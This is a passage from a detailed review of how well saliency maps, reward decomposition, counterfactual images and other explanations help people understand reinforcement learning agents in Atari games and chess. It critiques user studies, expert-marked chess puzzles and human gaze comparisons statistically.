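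Results varied widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. Participants did better with screenshots in test 2 (p = 0.027) and better with maps in tests 3 and 9 (p = 0.007 and 0.025). None of these results would pass the usual strict correction for ten comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.005. An overall test of whether the effect of the maps varied between scenes gave p = 0.005, so some variation is likely, although the results for individual scenes are uncertain.

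Test 9 shows how a map might help. Ms. Pac-Man was moving down and could either turn left towards a cherry or continue towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that she would go left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that she would keep going down, and they pointed to the dark marks where the pellets were.

Iyer and colleagues interpret this as people projecting their own idea of good play onto the agent and being corrected by the map. That is plausible, but the map also removed the picture of the cherry, which had tempted the other group. Screenshots with the cherry disguised would show whether people needed the saliency scores or only needed to stop seeing the cherry.

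Olson and colleagues avoided prediction tasks for Atari because agents can succeed in ways people find unintuitive. They cite earlier work in which people who used explanations to predict an agent's actions sometimes did worse than random guessing. Gyevnar and Towers add that a single action may reveal little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify the agent's goal instead.

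Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking people which change to the game would make the agent act differently. This suits saliency maps because a perturbation map records what happens when something changes. In test 9, for example, an experimenter could ask people whether Ms. Pac-Man would still go down if the pellets below her were gone, then remove them and see what the agent does.

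## Understanding how an agent behaves and what it is after

A person can predict an agent's next turn without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations give people this broader understanding, and have rarely tested explanations on people at all. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning.

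Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who do involve people often ask them only for ratings, such as how comprehensible an explanation is. They argue that ratings capture opinions, and that researchers should also measure whether an explanation changes what people do. Three controlled studies have done this for saliency maps, comparing them with other kinds of explanation, and maps alone did not clearly help in any of them.

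### Describing an agent in a simple strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into the kinds of reward the agent expects. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects, such as a fort, a tank or a town. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

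Their agent distinguished six kinds of reward, including damage to an enemy fort and the destruction of a friendly one. A separate neural network estimated the future total for each kind, and the agent added the six estimates:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The screen showed the six estimates for each possible attack as bars. Suppose one attack has bars of +120 for harm to enemies and −30 for harm to friends, while another has +80 and −5. The agent chooses the first attack because its total is higher, 90 against 75, and a viewer can see that this choice trades more harm to friends for more harm to enemies. The agent uses these estimates to choose, so the bars do not raise the doubts that saliency maps do about whether they reflect how the agent decides.

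To make the saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues changed one meaningful property of an object at a time. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a big object small, swapped a city for a fort, or altered an object's health by 30%. They made a separate map for each kind of change.

The 124 participants were people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They saw maps, bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions they predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation. At the end they described the agent's method in writing.

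Anderson and colleagues marked these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, or their understanding of how the agent works. They gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. They added a little for finer points and deducted a little for mistakes, such as writing that the agent tried to preserve its own health. Two researchers marked a fifth of the answers independently and agreed more than 80% of the time, so one of them marked the rest.

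They plot the scores and print significance tests rather than averages. The size of each effect can be worked out roughly from the tests, assuming equal groups:

| Comparison | p-value | Approximate difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 | 0.31 |

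Anderson and colleagues conclude that it took both explanations to produce a significant improvement over the control group. With four equal groups, the gap between the group that saw both explanations and the group that saw neither always equals the average effect of the bars plus the average effect of the maps. When both effects are positive, this gap is the largest and the easiest to detect with about 30 people per group, so the result doesn't show that maps and bars work especially well together. On these rough figures, the bars accounted for about three-fifths of the gain.

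The p-values may also be slightly too small, because Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned conditions to lab sessions rather than to individuals, and people in the same session may have resembled each other.

The written answers suggest that the bars helped people notice a real fault in the agent's expectations. Eight people noticed that the agent was "paranoid", meaning it expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. All eight were in the two groups that saw the bars, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if the bars made no difference. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random, which included attacking friends, and its estimates still included such accidents after the random moves had stopped.

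The evidence that the maps have a special strength is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen maps. A split at least that favourable to the maps would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

At every decision, people who saw both maps and bars took longer than the control group, and the extra time was more than maps alone and bars alone added combined. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. On three of the 14 decisions, they were the worst at predicting the attack, and people with no explanation were the best.

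### Adding maps to well-chosen clips

People can also learn how an agent behaves by watching it play, but an agent may spend much of a game in situations where its choice hardly matters. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to pick out the moments that matter most. It scores the importance of each state as

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

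The program picks the states with the largest gaps, skipping any that look too much like one it has already picked. This produced a video of five short clips. For comparison, the researchers made videos of five clips drawn at random from the same recorded play. They also made a second version of every video with a green saliency map over the screen, generated with a selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

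The 133 participants were recruited online, and each saw one of the four kinds of video. The videos showed three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One trained on the ordinary score, another earned reward only for power pills, and the third received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

Participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to it. The researchers had decided beforehand how to score these choices. For the power-pill agent, choosing power pills or Pac-Man earned a point and choosing anything else lost one. Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the higher-scoring agent.

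| Video | Object score, all three agents | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction when describing strategies, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important clips | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Better clips significantly raised the object score, with maps (p < 0.001) and without them (p = 0.008). Maps had no significant effect on any measure. Huber and colleagues rejected their prediction that maps would matter more than the choice of clips when people described strategies.

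With random clips, the maps may even have done harm. The test for an improvement in the object score gave p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would have given about 0.035. One such result among many could be due to chance, but this evidence of harm is at least as strong as the evidence for any benefit.

Huber and colleagues ran nine tests for a benefit from saliency maps, and two narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. With random clips, the share of correct choices between agents was 65% with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). With important clips, the average mark for the written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). If maps did nothing and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least two of the nine p-values falling below 0.1.

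If the better descriptions do reflect a real effect, the maps made people more likely to write that the agent relied on the area immediately around Pac-Man. The important clips helped people name the agent's goal. Huber and colleagues conclude that maps convey what the agent attends to and clips convey what it intends. This seems a fair reading of the pattern, although the support for the claim about maps is weak.

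Many participants apparently ignored the maps. When people who had seen maps justified their answers about an agent's strategy, fewer than a third of the justifications mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some people misread the maps of an agent that had not yet learned what was important. Its highlights were spread widely, and they thought this meant the agent was good because it seemed to be taking more into account.

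Training might fix this. Among the 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw important clips with maps chose the better agent an average of 2.5 times out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the same clips without maps. Huber and colleagues suggest that raw heat maps may be better suited to debugging than to explaining an agent to the public. Each condition had only four or five such people, so this is only a guess, though one worth testing.

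They also suggest that the agents may not have been looking directly at the objects they were pursuing, because the maps did not help people tell the goals apart. This may be right, but the result is poor evidence for it, since people would have done just as badly if the maps had highlighted the right objects and people had failed to use that information.

### Naming what an agent values

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) put a similar question to people who saw counterfactual pictures, the kind of explanation Olson and colleagues had used to expose a flawed Space Invaders agent. They developed a new way to generate these pictures. In one example, Pac-Man does not take the shortest path to a pill. In the counterfactual picture, a ghost has been removed and Pac-Man heads straight for the pill, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

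Participants saw five important moments for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another earned reward only for power pills, and the third only for staying alive. For each agent, participants could select up to two objects, and they earned a point if they chose the one the agent valued, either alone or with Pac-Man.

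People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points out of 3. Those who saw pictures made by Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new pictures averaged 1.65. The group with the new pictures scored significantly higher than those who saw none (p = 0.001) and those who saw the older method's pictures (p = 0.038).

The exclusions favour the new method somewhat. The researchers recruited 30 people for each condition and dropped those who never looked at the counterfactuals, wrote nonsense or rushed. This removed seven people from the group with the new pictures and nobody from the control group, whose members had no counterfactuals to ignore. Even if those seven had scored only 0.8 each, their group would still have averaged about 1.45.

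People learned what the agents valued from the redrawn frames, even though the frames were often wrong about which action the agent would choose. When the researchers fed these frames back to the agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time.

Knowing what an agent valued still did not help people pick the right agent. Participants chose which of two agents should play for them to score more points, and which to survive longer, and neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference. Huber and colleagues point out that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score far more by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

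They also compare their result with two earlier ones, reporting that participants reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactuals and 60% with reward decomposition. (Their printed average of 1.65 out of 3 would be 55%.) The ranking is unreliable because the saliency map study deducted marks for wrong objects, while the counterfactual study only withheld the point. It is safer to compare each explanation with the control group in its own study. Adding maps to important clips raised the object score from 2.50 to 2.55, whereas the new counterfactuals doubled the score in their study.

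The figure for reward decomposition comes from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which replaced saliency maps with reward bars because the maps had proved lacking. Unlike maps and counterfactuals, reward bars require an engineer to build the agent around separate kinds of reward from the start.

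### Guessing the goal from one explanation

SARFA did not feature in any of these studies. Towers and colleagues tested it with 100 people recruited online, on a question with a definite right answer. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each on a different reward:

- *Eat dots*: 1 point for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 point for each energy pill and 1 for each ghost eaten while blue.
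- *Survive*: half a point for every step alive.
- *Lose a life*: minus half a point for every step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

For each question, participants saw a frame with one explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, a forecast in words and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, a statement of the agent's next action, or a SARFA map. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. For each kind, they also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence, how easy the explanation made it to identify the goal, and how well it helped them understand the goal.

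| Explanation | Correct answers out of 400 | Reported accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example video | 213 | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 140 | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 115 | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 91 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Someone guessing at random among four goals would be right 25% of the time, or 100 times in 400, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7. SARFA's 91 correct answers are about one standard deviation below that, which could easily happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 19% to 27%, which rules out any large benefit.

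The results for individuals also look like guesswork. With SARFA, 67 of the 100 people got at least one of their four answers right, and five got three or four right. If everyone had guessed at random, the expected numbers would be 68 and five.

Even so, Towers and colleagues argue that the maps misled people in a consistent way. For each of the four agents, the most popular answer was wrong:

- People mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that hunted energy pills and ghosts.
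- They mistook the hunter for the agent trained to survive.
- They mistook the survivor for the hunter.
- They mistook the agent trying to die for the one eating dots.

The researchers suggest that viewers and networks disagree about which features matter for a given goal. That may be true, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people chose at random, the most popular answer would still be wrong for all four agents about 32% of the time. The clearest confusion is the last one, where 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots" and no other goal got more than 25. A general preference for that answer could explain part of this. When the next action was stated, people chose "survive" or "eat dots" 255 times out of 400, though those goals were correct only half the time.

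The averages for two other explanations also hide large differences between agents. With reward forecasts, viewers were right 50.5% of the time about the agent trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards and they had only to notice the minus sign. For the other three agents, they were right about 30% of the time. Stating the next action worked best for the agent trying to survive, at 46.5%, but people favoured the answer "survive" whichever agent they saw.

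Both of the more accurate methods came from Towers's own earlier research, and both look ahead, which suits a question about goals. The SARFA chess study has a similar weakness, because Puri and colleagues designed both SARFA and the test on which it did best.

Towers and colleagues list several reservations about their own study. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, so their scores were sensitive to slips. The survey had no attention checks once the main questions began, and the median participant finished all of it in about 14 minutes. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals badly, so their behaviour may not have matched any of the descriptions well. But these problems affected all four explanations, and people still identified the goal from a video more than half the time, so most of them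 must have understood the question.

The study had no group without explanations, so Towers and colleagues compare each method with chance. Chance is a reasonable baseline here because they paired each of the 20 frames with explanations of all four agents, which meant the frame alone gave no clue to the right answer. People who saw only the frames would have averaged 25%, however they guessed.

No group watched the agents play in the ordinary way, as anyone debugging an agent would. The example videos come close to this, and they easily did best. Huber and colleagues' clips also suggest that watching an agent play helps, since people learned its goals mainly by seeing what it did at important moments.

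Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain statement of the agent's next action could serve as the "no explanation" baseline, to check whether people can answer without learning anything about how the agent decides. SARFA did no better than this baseline. Its accuracy was six points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance by a simple calculation.

### Did the test ask the wrong question?

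A defender of SARFA can reply that the method explains one action in one state and shouldn't be expected to reveal a long-run goal. Saulières's survey similarly groups methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and he puts saliency maps in the last group.

The reply is right about fidelity. An agent that flees from ghosts and an agent that runs into them both need to know where the ghosts are. An accurate map could highlight the same ghost for both, so a viewer could not tell from it which agent was trying to avoid the ghost. SARFA could therefore be completely faithful to all four agents without helping people identify their goals. The result is also consistent with SARFA's success on chess puzzles, where everyone already knows that the goal is to win.

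But the reply also implies an important limit on what saliency maps can show. Researchers have often used maps to support claims about strategy, as Atrey and colleagues documented, and such claims go well beyond a single action. If a map can't help people tell an agent that is trying to survive from one that is trying to die, a researcher who infers a strategy from maps must be getting much of the answer from another source, such as watching the game.

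A researcher who studies many maps alongside the game has more to work with than someone who sees one still picture and spends under a minute on each question. Participants in the 2021 study by Huber and colleagues came closer to the researcher's situation, because they saw moving maps over five clips and could pause at any time. The maps still did not help them identify the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. Those maps were not made with SARFA, which might have done better under the same conditions.

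A test of something between a single action and the final goal would be fairer to SARFA. Gyevnar and Towers propose asking people to predict the agent's sub-goal for the next handful of actions, such as crossing the nearest bridge. However, there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label the states by hand. Asking about the overall goal avoids this problem because the experimenter chose the reward. Even then, an agent that learned badly may be pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on.

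### Feeling sure and being right

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether SARFA had helped them. They marked 188 of their 400 SARFA answers "confident" or "very confident", and only 24% of those were correct. With the stated next action, 21% of "very confident" answers were correct, compared with 29% of "neutral" ones. Accuracy clearly rose with confidence only with the example videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, excluding five "very unconfident" answers.

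The overall ratings were little better as a guide to accuracy. People rated the next action almost as highly as the videos for understanding (3.50 against 3.56), although they were 24 points less accurate with it. A sentence saying that Ms. Pac-Man will go left is easy to grasp, and people may have thought it told them more than it did. Reward forecasts got the lowest rating on all three questions despite coming second in accuracy. The ratings still had some value, since the most accurate explanation also got the highest ratings, and SARFA's 2.72 for ease suggests that many people knew they were struggling.

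Towers and colleagues see the same problem in other studies, including the one with counterfactual pictures, and describe it as poor performance combined with high confidence. In *GANterfactual-RL*, however, the opposite happened, as the new pictures doubled people's scores without making them more satisfied than people who saw none. The test for higher satisfaction gave p = 0.996, so they were probably less satisfied. A researcher who relied on satisfaction alone would have rejected the explanation that worked best. Some participants complained of visual flaws in the pictures, and the extra effort of interpreting them may also have lowered satisfaction.

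Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, partly because people may not adopt a tool they dislike. They also want to know whether people's beliefs match their performance, since someone who is sure of a false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. In the goal study, people were confident or very confident but wrong in 159 of 400 answers with the stated next action, 143 with SARFA, 117 with the videos and 114 with the reward forecasts. The reward forecasts produced slightly fewer confident mistakes than the videos, even though people liked the forecasts least and the videos most.

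## Comparing maps with expert marks and human gaze

Each new kind of saliency map requires a new user study with new participants. Some researchers avoid this by collecting human judgements once and using a program to score any number of maps against them. They have used chess experts' marks on important pieces and recordings of where people looked while playing Atari games. These scores measure plausibility, because they compare a map with human judgements rather than with the agent.

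### One hundred marked puzzles

Puri and colleagues built a dataset of 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it.

In one of the paper's example positions, White gives up a rook by capturing on d6. After Black's rook recaptures, White's bishop pins it to the king, and White can then attack the pinned rook with the e4 pawn. A beginner might notice only the two rooks, but an expert would probably mark the bishop and the pawn as well.

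Experts marked each piece as important or not, while a saliency map gives each piece a number, so Puri and colleagues compared the two with ROC curves. Suppose a position has eight pieces, and a map gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the three that the experts marked and 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the other five. Making a list of important pieces from this map requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the list includes two of the three marked pieces and one unmarked piece. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 adds the third marked piece and no more unmarked ones. The ROC curve plots the share of marked pieces included against the share of unmarked pieces included, for every possible threshold.

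The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked piece outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. In the example there are 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The map gets 13 of them in the right order and fails on two, because the unmarked piece with 0.7 outscores the marked pieces with 0.6 and 0.3. The ROC AUC is therefore 13/15, or about 0.87. Random scores would average 0.5. (Researchers also use "AUC" for the area under an insertion curve, which involves no human marks.)

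SARFA's ROC AUC on the 100 puzzles was 0.92. Puri and colleagues plot the curves for the methods of Greydanus and Iyer on the same chart and conclude that SARFA better identifies the pieces people consider relevant. In the text, they give no ROC AUC for the other two methods and no margin of error for the comparison.

They also used the puzzles to test SARFA's formula, which takes the harmonic mean of Δp (how far the chosen move's share falls) and K (how little the other moves' relative shares change). The harmonic mean matched the experts' marks better than either term alone or the average, geometric mean or minimum of the two.

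### How much the 0.92 means

Puri and colleagues do not report how often the three experts agreed, so it is hard to judge how good 0.92 is. If the experts nearly always marked the same pieces, a map that misorders 8% of pairs still falls short of them, but if they often disagreed, a fourth expert might score no higher than 0.92. Scoring each expert's marks against those of the other two would have given a human score for comparison. The majority vote also discards any piece that only one expert marked, which might be the subtlest part of the tactic.

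The dataset would also be more informative if SARFA had to beat a simple baseline, such as a map that highlights only the moving piece. In the eight-piece example, that map scores 0.67 if the experts marked the moving piece. Adding another marked piece, such as the captured one, raises the score to 0.83. Either map could be drawn from the move alone, without any information about why the engine chose it.

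The ROC AUC also depends on which squares are included. Puri and colleagues describe the scores as applying to "the piece on the square", which suggests that they left out the empty ones. Including 56 empty squares with a score of 0 would raise the example's ROC AUC from 0.87 to 0.99, because ranking pieces above squares that nobody could have marked would count in the map's favor. An expert might well mark the black king in the pin on d6, but SARFA gives kings no score, and the paper doesn't explain how the comparison treats them.

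Puri and colleagues compared the six versions of the formula on the same 100 puzzles they used to rank SARFA against its rivals. Choosing the best of several versions on a set of puzzles tends to inflate the winner's score on that set, and the older methods had no such advantage. The effect is probably small. If the ROC AUC varied from puzzle to puzzle with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 100 puzzles would have a standard error of 0.01, and picking the best of six unrelated formulas would raise the winner's average by only about 0.013. These formulas share components, so the gain would be smaller still. Tuning on half of the puzzles and testing on the rest would have avoided this bias.

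Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps were stable. For each puzzle, they removed a random piece that the experts had not marked, computed new maps, and scored them again. They then did the same with a random piece that SARFA had labelled unimportant. The ROC AUC was 0.92 both times. This is reassuring, since a map that changed completely whenever an irrelevant pawn was removed would be of little use. However, it is not evidence that the map accurately reflects the engine, because a map drawn from the move alone would also pass.

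### Recording where Atari players look

Gaze is less deliberate than marks, which people make after thinking about the position. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' saliency maps with the gaze of expert players in six Atari games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest.

Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, which makes players' eye movements rushed and inaccurate. Guo and colleagues used an existing dataset, Atari-HEAD, whose creators had slowed the games almost to a frame at a time. With time to look properly, the players scored about 35 times as high as the human players in earlier reinforcement learning papers.

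Agents make mistakes that experts don't, so they reach situations with no recorded human gaze. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict where an expert would look, given four consecutive frames. Its predictions on complete games held out of training had an average ROC AUC of 0.968 and a correlation of 0.562 with the real gaze. The "human" map in most of their comparisons is this network's prediction, so it lacks any player habits that the network failed to learn.

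The agents learned with PPO, a common training algorithm. Guo and colleagues used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to make maps for 100 frames from each game. Five agents trained from different random starting points had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924, and the researchers averaged the five agents' maps.

They compared the maps with human gaze in two ways. The correlation coefficient measures how far the two maps are bright in the same places, and it penalises a map equally for highlighting too much and too little. This may be unfair to the agent, because people can attend to things they aren't looking at. The other measure is the KL divergence, which also appears in SARFA's formula:

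KL = Σ Q ln (Q / P)

where P is the agent's map and Q is the human map, each scaled to add up to 1, and the sum runs over the pixels. It penalises the agent mainly for ignoring places where people look.

For example, suppose a person's gaze is 80% on the ball and 20% on the paddle. An agent's map that puts 40% on the ball, 10% on the paddle and 50% on the displayed score has a KL of 0.69. One that puts 1% on the ball and 99% on the paddle has a KL of 3.19. Highlighting the displayed score raises the KL because it leaves less of the total for the ball and paddle, but putting almost nothing on the ball raises it far more.

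### Do better agents have more human maps?

Averaged over the six games, the correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 at the end. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents' attention gradually becomes more human-like. The untrained networks already reached more than half of the final correlation, apparently because their random weights responded to the same visually striking objects that people look at. A map can therefore look fairly plausible without reflecting anything the agent has learned.

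They also checked whether a game's score rose with the similarity. For comparison, they measured how similar the agents' maps were to a map of motion between frames and to a map of features such as strong colours and edges. The table gives the correlation between the score and each kind of similarity over training.

| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Visual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
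| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |

Guo and colleagues write that small changes in similarity to human attention are "reliable predictors of performance change". This seems too strong, because each correlation rests on about ten points during training, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, resemblance to a plain map of movement predicted performance almost as well as resemblance to human gaze. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is missing from the table, the maps also became more human-like, but the agents never scored a point.

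Comparing different agents avoids the problem of shared trends. Guo and colleagues applied the same measure to agents trained with six other algorithms and found an average correlation of 0.631 between score and similarity to human gaze, excluding Montezuma's Revenge. The figure is rough because there are so few algorithms, but it suggests that successful agents tend to depend on the things people look at, as one would expect in games where the ball or the nearest enemy matters to any competent player.

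### Where gaze and maps disagree

Disagreements between the maps and human gaze show more clearly what raises a gaze score. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors and found that the maps were, on average, most human-like at 0.9. With higher values, the agents also responded to things that matter only in the long run. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, these agents' maps highlighted the oxygen bar, which people seldom look at.

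People know that oxygen matters, but they remember roughly how much is left and only check the bar now and then. A faithful map of an agent that tracks its oxygen would therefore get a lower similarity score for highlighting something that an expert player also keeps in mind. The far-sighted agents did play worse, and the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 scored 15% more than the one with the usual 0.99. But the most human-like Seaquest maps came from a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent with the highest similarity score wasn't the best player.

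Guo and colleagues also collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, which the agent played almost perfectly. They reasoned that an agent can fail either by not attending to the right object or by attending to it and choosing a bad action. They suspected poor perception when the agent's map before a mistake was less human-like than usual, and a poor decision when it was more human-like.

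The maps became less human-like before mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge, where one example shows the agent overlooking an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, they became more human-like when the agent was about to lose a life. One Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it. A very close ghost may influence both human players and agents, but the map doesn't show whether the agent is using the ghost's position to escape.

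The diagnosis assumes that the saliency map is accurate. If blurring an enemy fails to reveal that the agent depends on it, the agent appears to have poor perception even though it noticed the enemy. Guo and colleagues accept this kind of limit and recommend using disagreements with human gaze to find hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

### What chess players see without looking

The web page *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) describes the experts' marks as "what experts actually pay attention to". Eye-tracking research suggests that marks and gaze can differ a lot. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier findings that experts look at empty squares more often than intermediate players do. Experts also appear to look at the centre of a familiar group of pieces and take in the group with peripheral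 vision.

A gaze recording could therefore give a high score to an empty square between a bishop and its target and a low score to both pieces. SARFA can't mark empty squares, so it would lose points when compared with such a recording. Comparing it with the experts' marks doesn't reveal this limitation, because those marks cover only pieces. It is less certain that experts rely on peripheral vision. Researchers had mostly inferred that they do without testing it, according to *Supplementary data for the paper 'A role of peripheral vision in chess?'*, which describes a later experiment. In that experiment, players memorised positions through a window that moved with their gaze, then reconstructed them.

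Gaze carries information about chess skill. Sukhorukov and colleagues linked success on puzzles to looking at critical areas, and found that 73 of the 116 gaze features they examined were statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about six. But a gaze recording also includes the time players spend on moves they later reject, and it doesn't show whether a piece makes the tactic work or only looked promising.

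Averaging over people hides more of these differences. Le Louedec and colleagues combined recordings of 30 players, from beginners to experts, into a single map for each of 11 checkmate puzzles because the individual maps were too sparse to train a network on. For more data, they also made artificial attention maps from about 2,000 online games. These maps highlight the square a piece leaves, the square it reaches, the path between them, and the enemy king if it is in check. This is close to the moving-piece baseline for the expert marks, so using the artificial maps as a reference would reward saliency maps for showing the move.

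### When agreement is the wrong target

The main objection to all these scores is that a map can score higher by hiding the agent's real reasons. The experts' marks stay the same whichever agent chose the move. Puri and colleagues show example maps for the neural network LeelaZero as well as for Stockfish. If the two programs depend on different features of a position, accurate maps of them should differ, but the marks can't be right for both. A map of a weak program that found the move by luck would also be scored against the same marks.

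This does more harm when researchers use the score to choose a method. An agent may rely partly on something people consider irrelevant, like the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted in Breakout. A method that reveals the hints then scores lower than one that leaves them out, so researchers who repeatedly pick the higher-scoring method lose the information an engineer would need.

The objection is weaker for the chess puzzles than for Atari. In a forced tactic, the rules of chess limit how far the engine's reasons can differ from an expert's. In the Bb6 position, for example, removing the knight spoils the move for any player who calculates correctly. Agreement with experts is therefore also some evidence of fidelity, though weak. Quiet positions with several reasonable moves would be a harder test, because an engine is more likely to have unfamiliar reasons there, but the dataset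 contains only puzzles.

A defender of the scores can also reply that teaching is a legitimate aim. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME to chess as a step towards personalised lessons for novices. A novice needs to see the pieces a strong player would point out, and it matters little whether the engine weighed them the same way. Expert marks are therefore a sensible target for teaching, and a map that imitates them can cover positions no expert has annotated.

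Even so, a high score doesn't show that anyone learns from the map. SARFA did best both in the puzzle-solving study and when compared with expert marks, but the two versions of the puzzle study report different results for the older methods. Accuracy with Iyer and colleagues' maps is 59.51% in the version with fifteen players and 24.60% in the conference version with forty, though the figures for SARFA and for no map are the same in both. The score is also a poor guide for players who want to learn something new from an engine, since a map that matched the experts' marks perfectly would contain nothing the experts didn't already know.

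### Using behaviour as the reference

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with each other and tests their behaviour instead of relying on human judgement. The researchers add up the saliency of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average over 50 frames to get a profile of how the agent's saliency is divided among the objects. They use the same frames throughout training, so a change in the profile must come from a change in the network. A large or brightly coloured object might get high saliency from any network, but that wouldn't explain why two agents have different profiles on the same frames.

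In Breakout, saliency first moved from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle for agents trained with each of four algorithms, before the agents' play improved much. Later, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of them. The difference between the profiles also appeared with three other saliency methods.

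In an experiment with a custom version of Pong, saliency maps correctly highlighted an object that a human reference could miss. The researchers added a second ball that earned the agent nothing. A sensible player would ignore it, so a plausibility score would penalise a map for highlighting it. But the trained agents' maps gave it some saliency, and in 100 controlled trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, the agents sometimes went for the worthless one. They mostly chose the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

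These tests support conclusions about which objects an agent depends on, averaged over many frames, but they don't confirm any individual map. The Breakout result covers four algorithms, but these belong to two families that differ in many ways, so the match between saliency and fragility is less precise than it might seem. The researchers acknowledge that they have to define the objects in advance, which may hide relations such as distance and speed. For the Pong agent that followed its opponent, a profile could show that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the agent was using it to find the ball.

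## Testing whether a map reflects the agent's own computation

Researchers can also test fidelity without human judges. They either damage the network and check whether the map changes, or cover the screen and check whether uncovering the pixels the map marks as important quickly restores the agent's output. Researchers first used both tests on image classifiers, and Huber and colleagues later ran them on Atari agents.

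### Randomising the network

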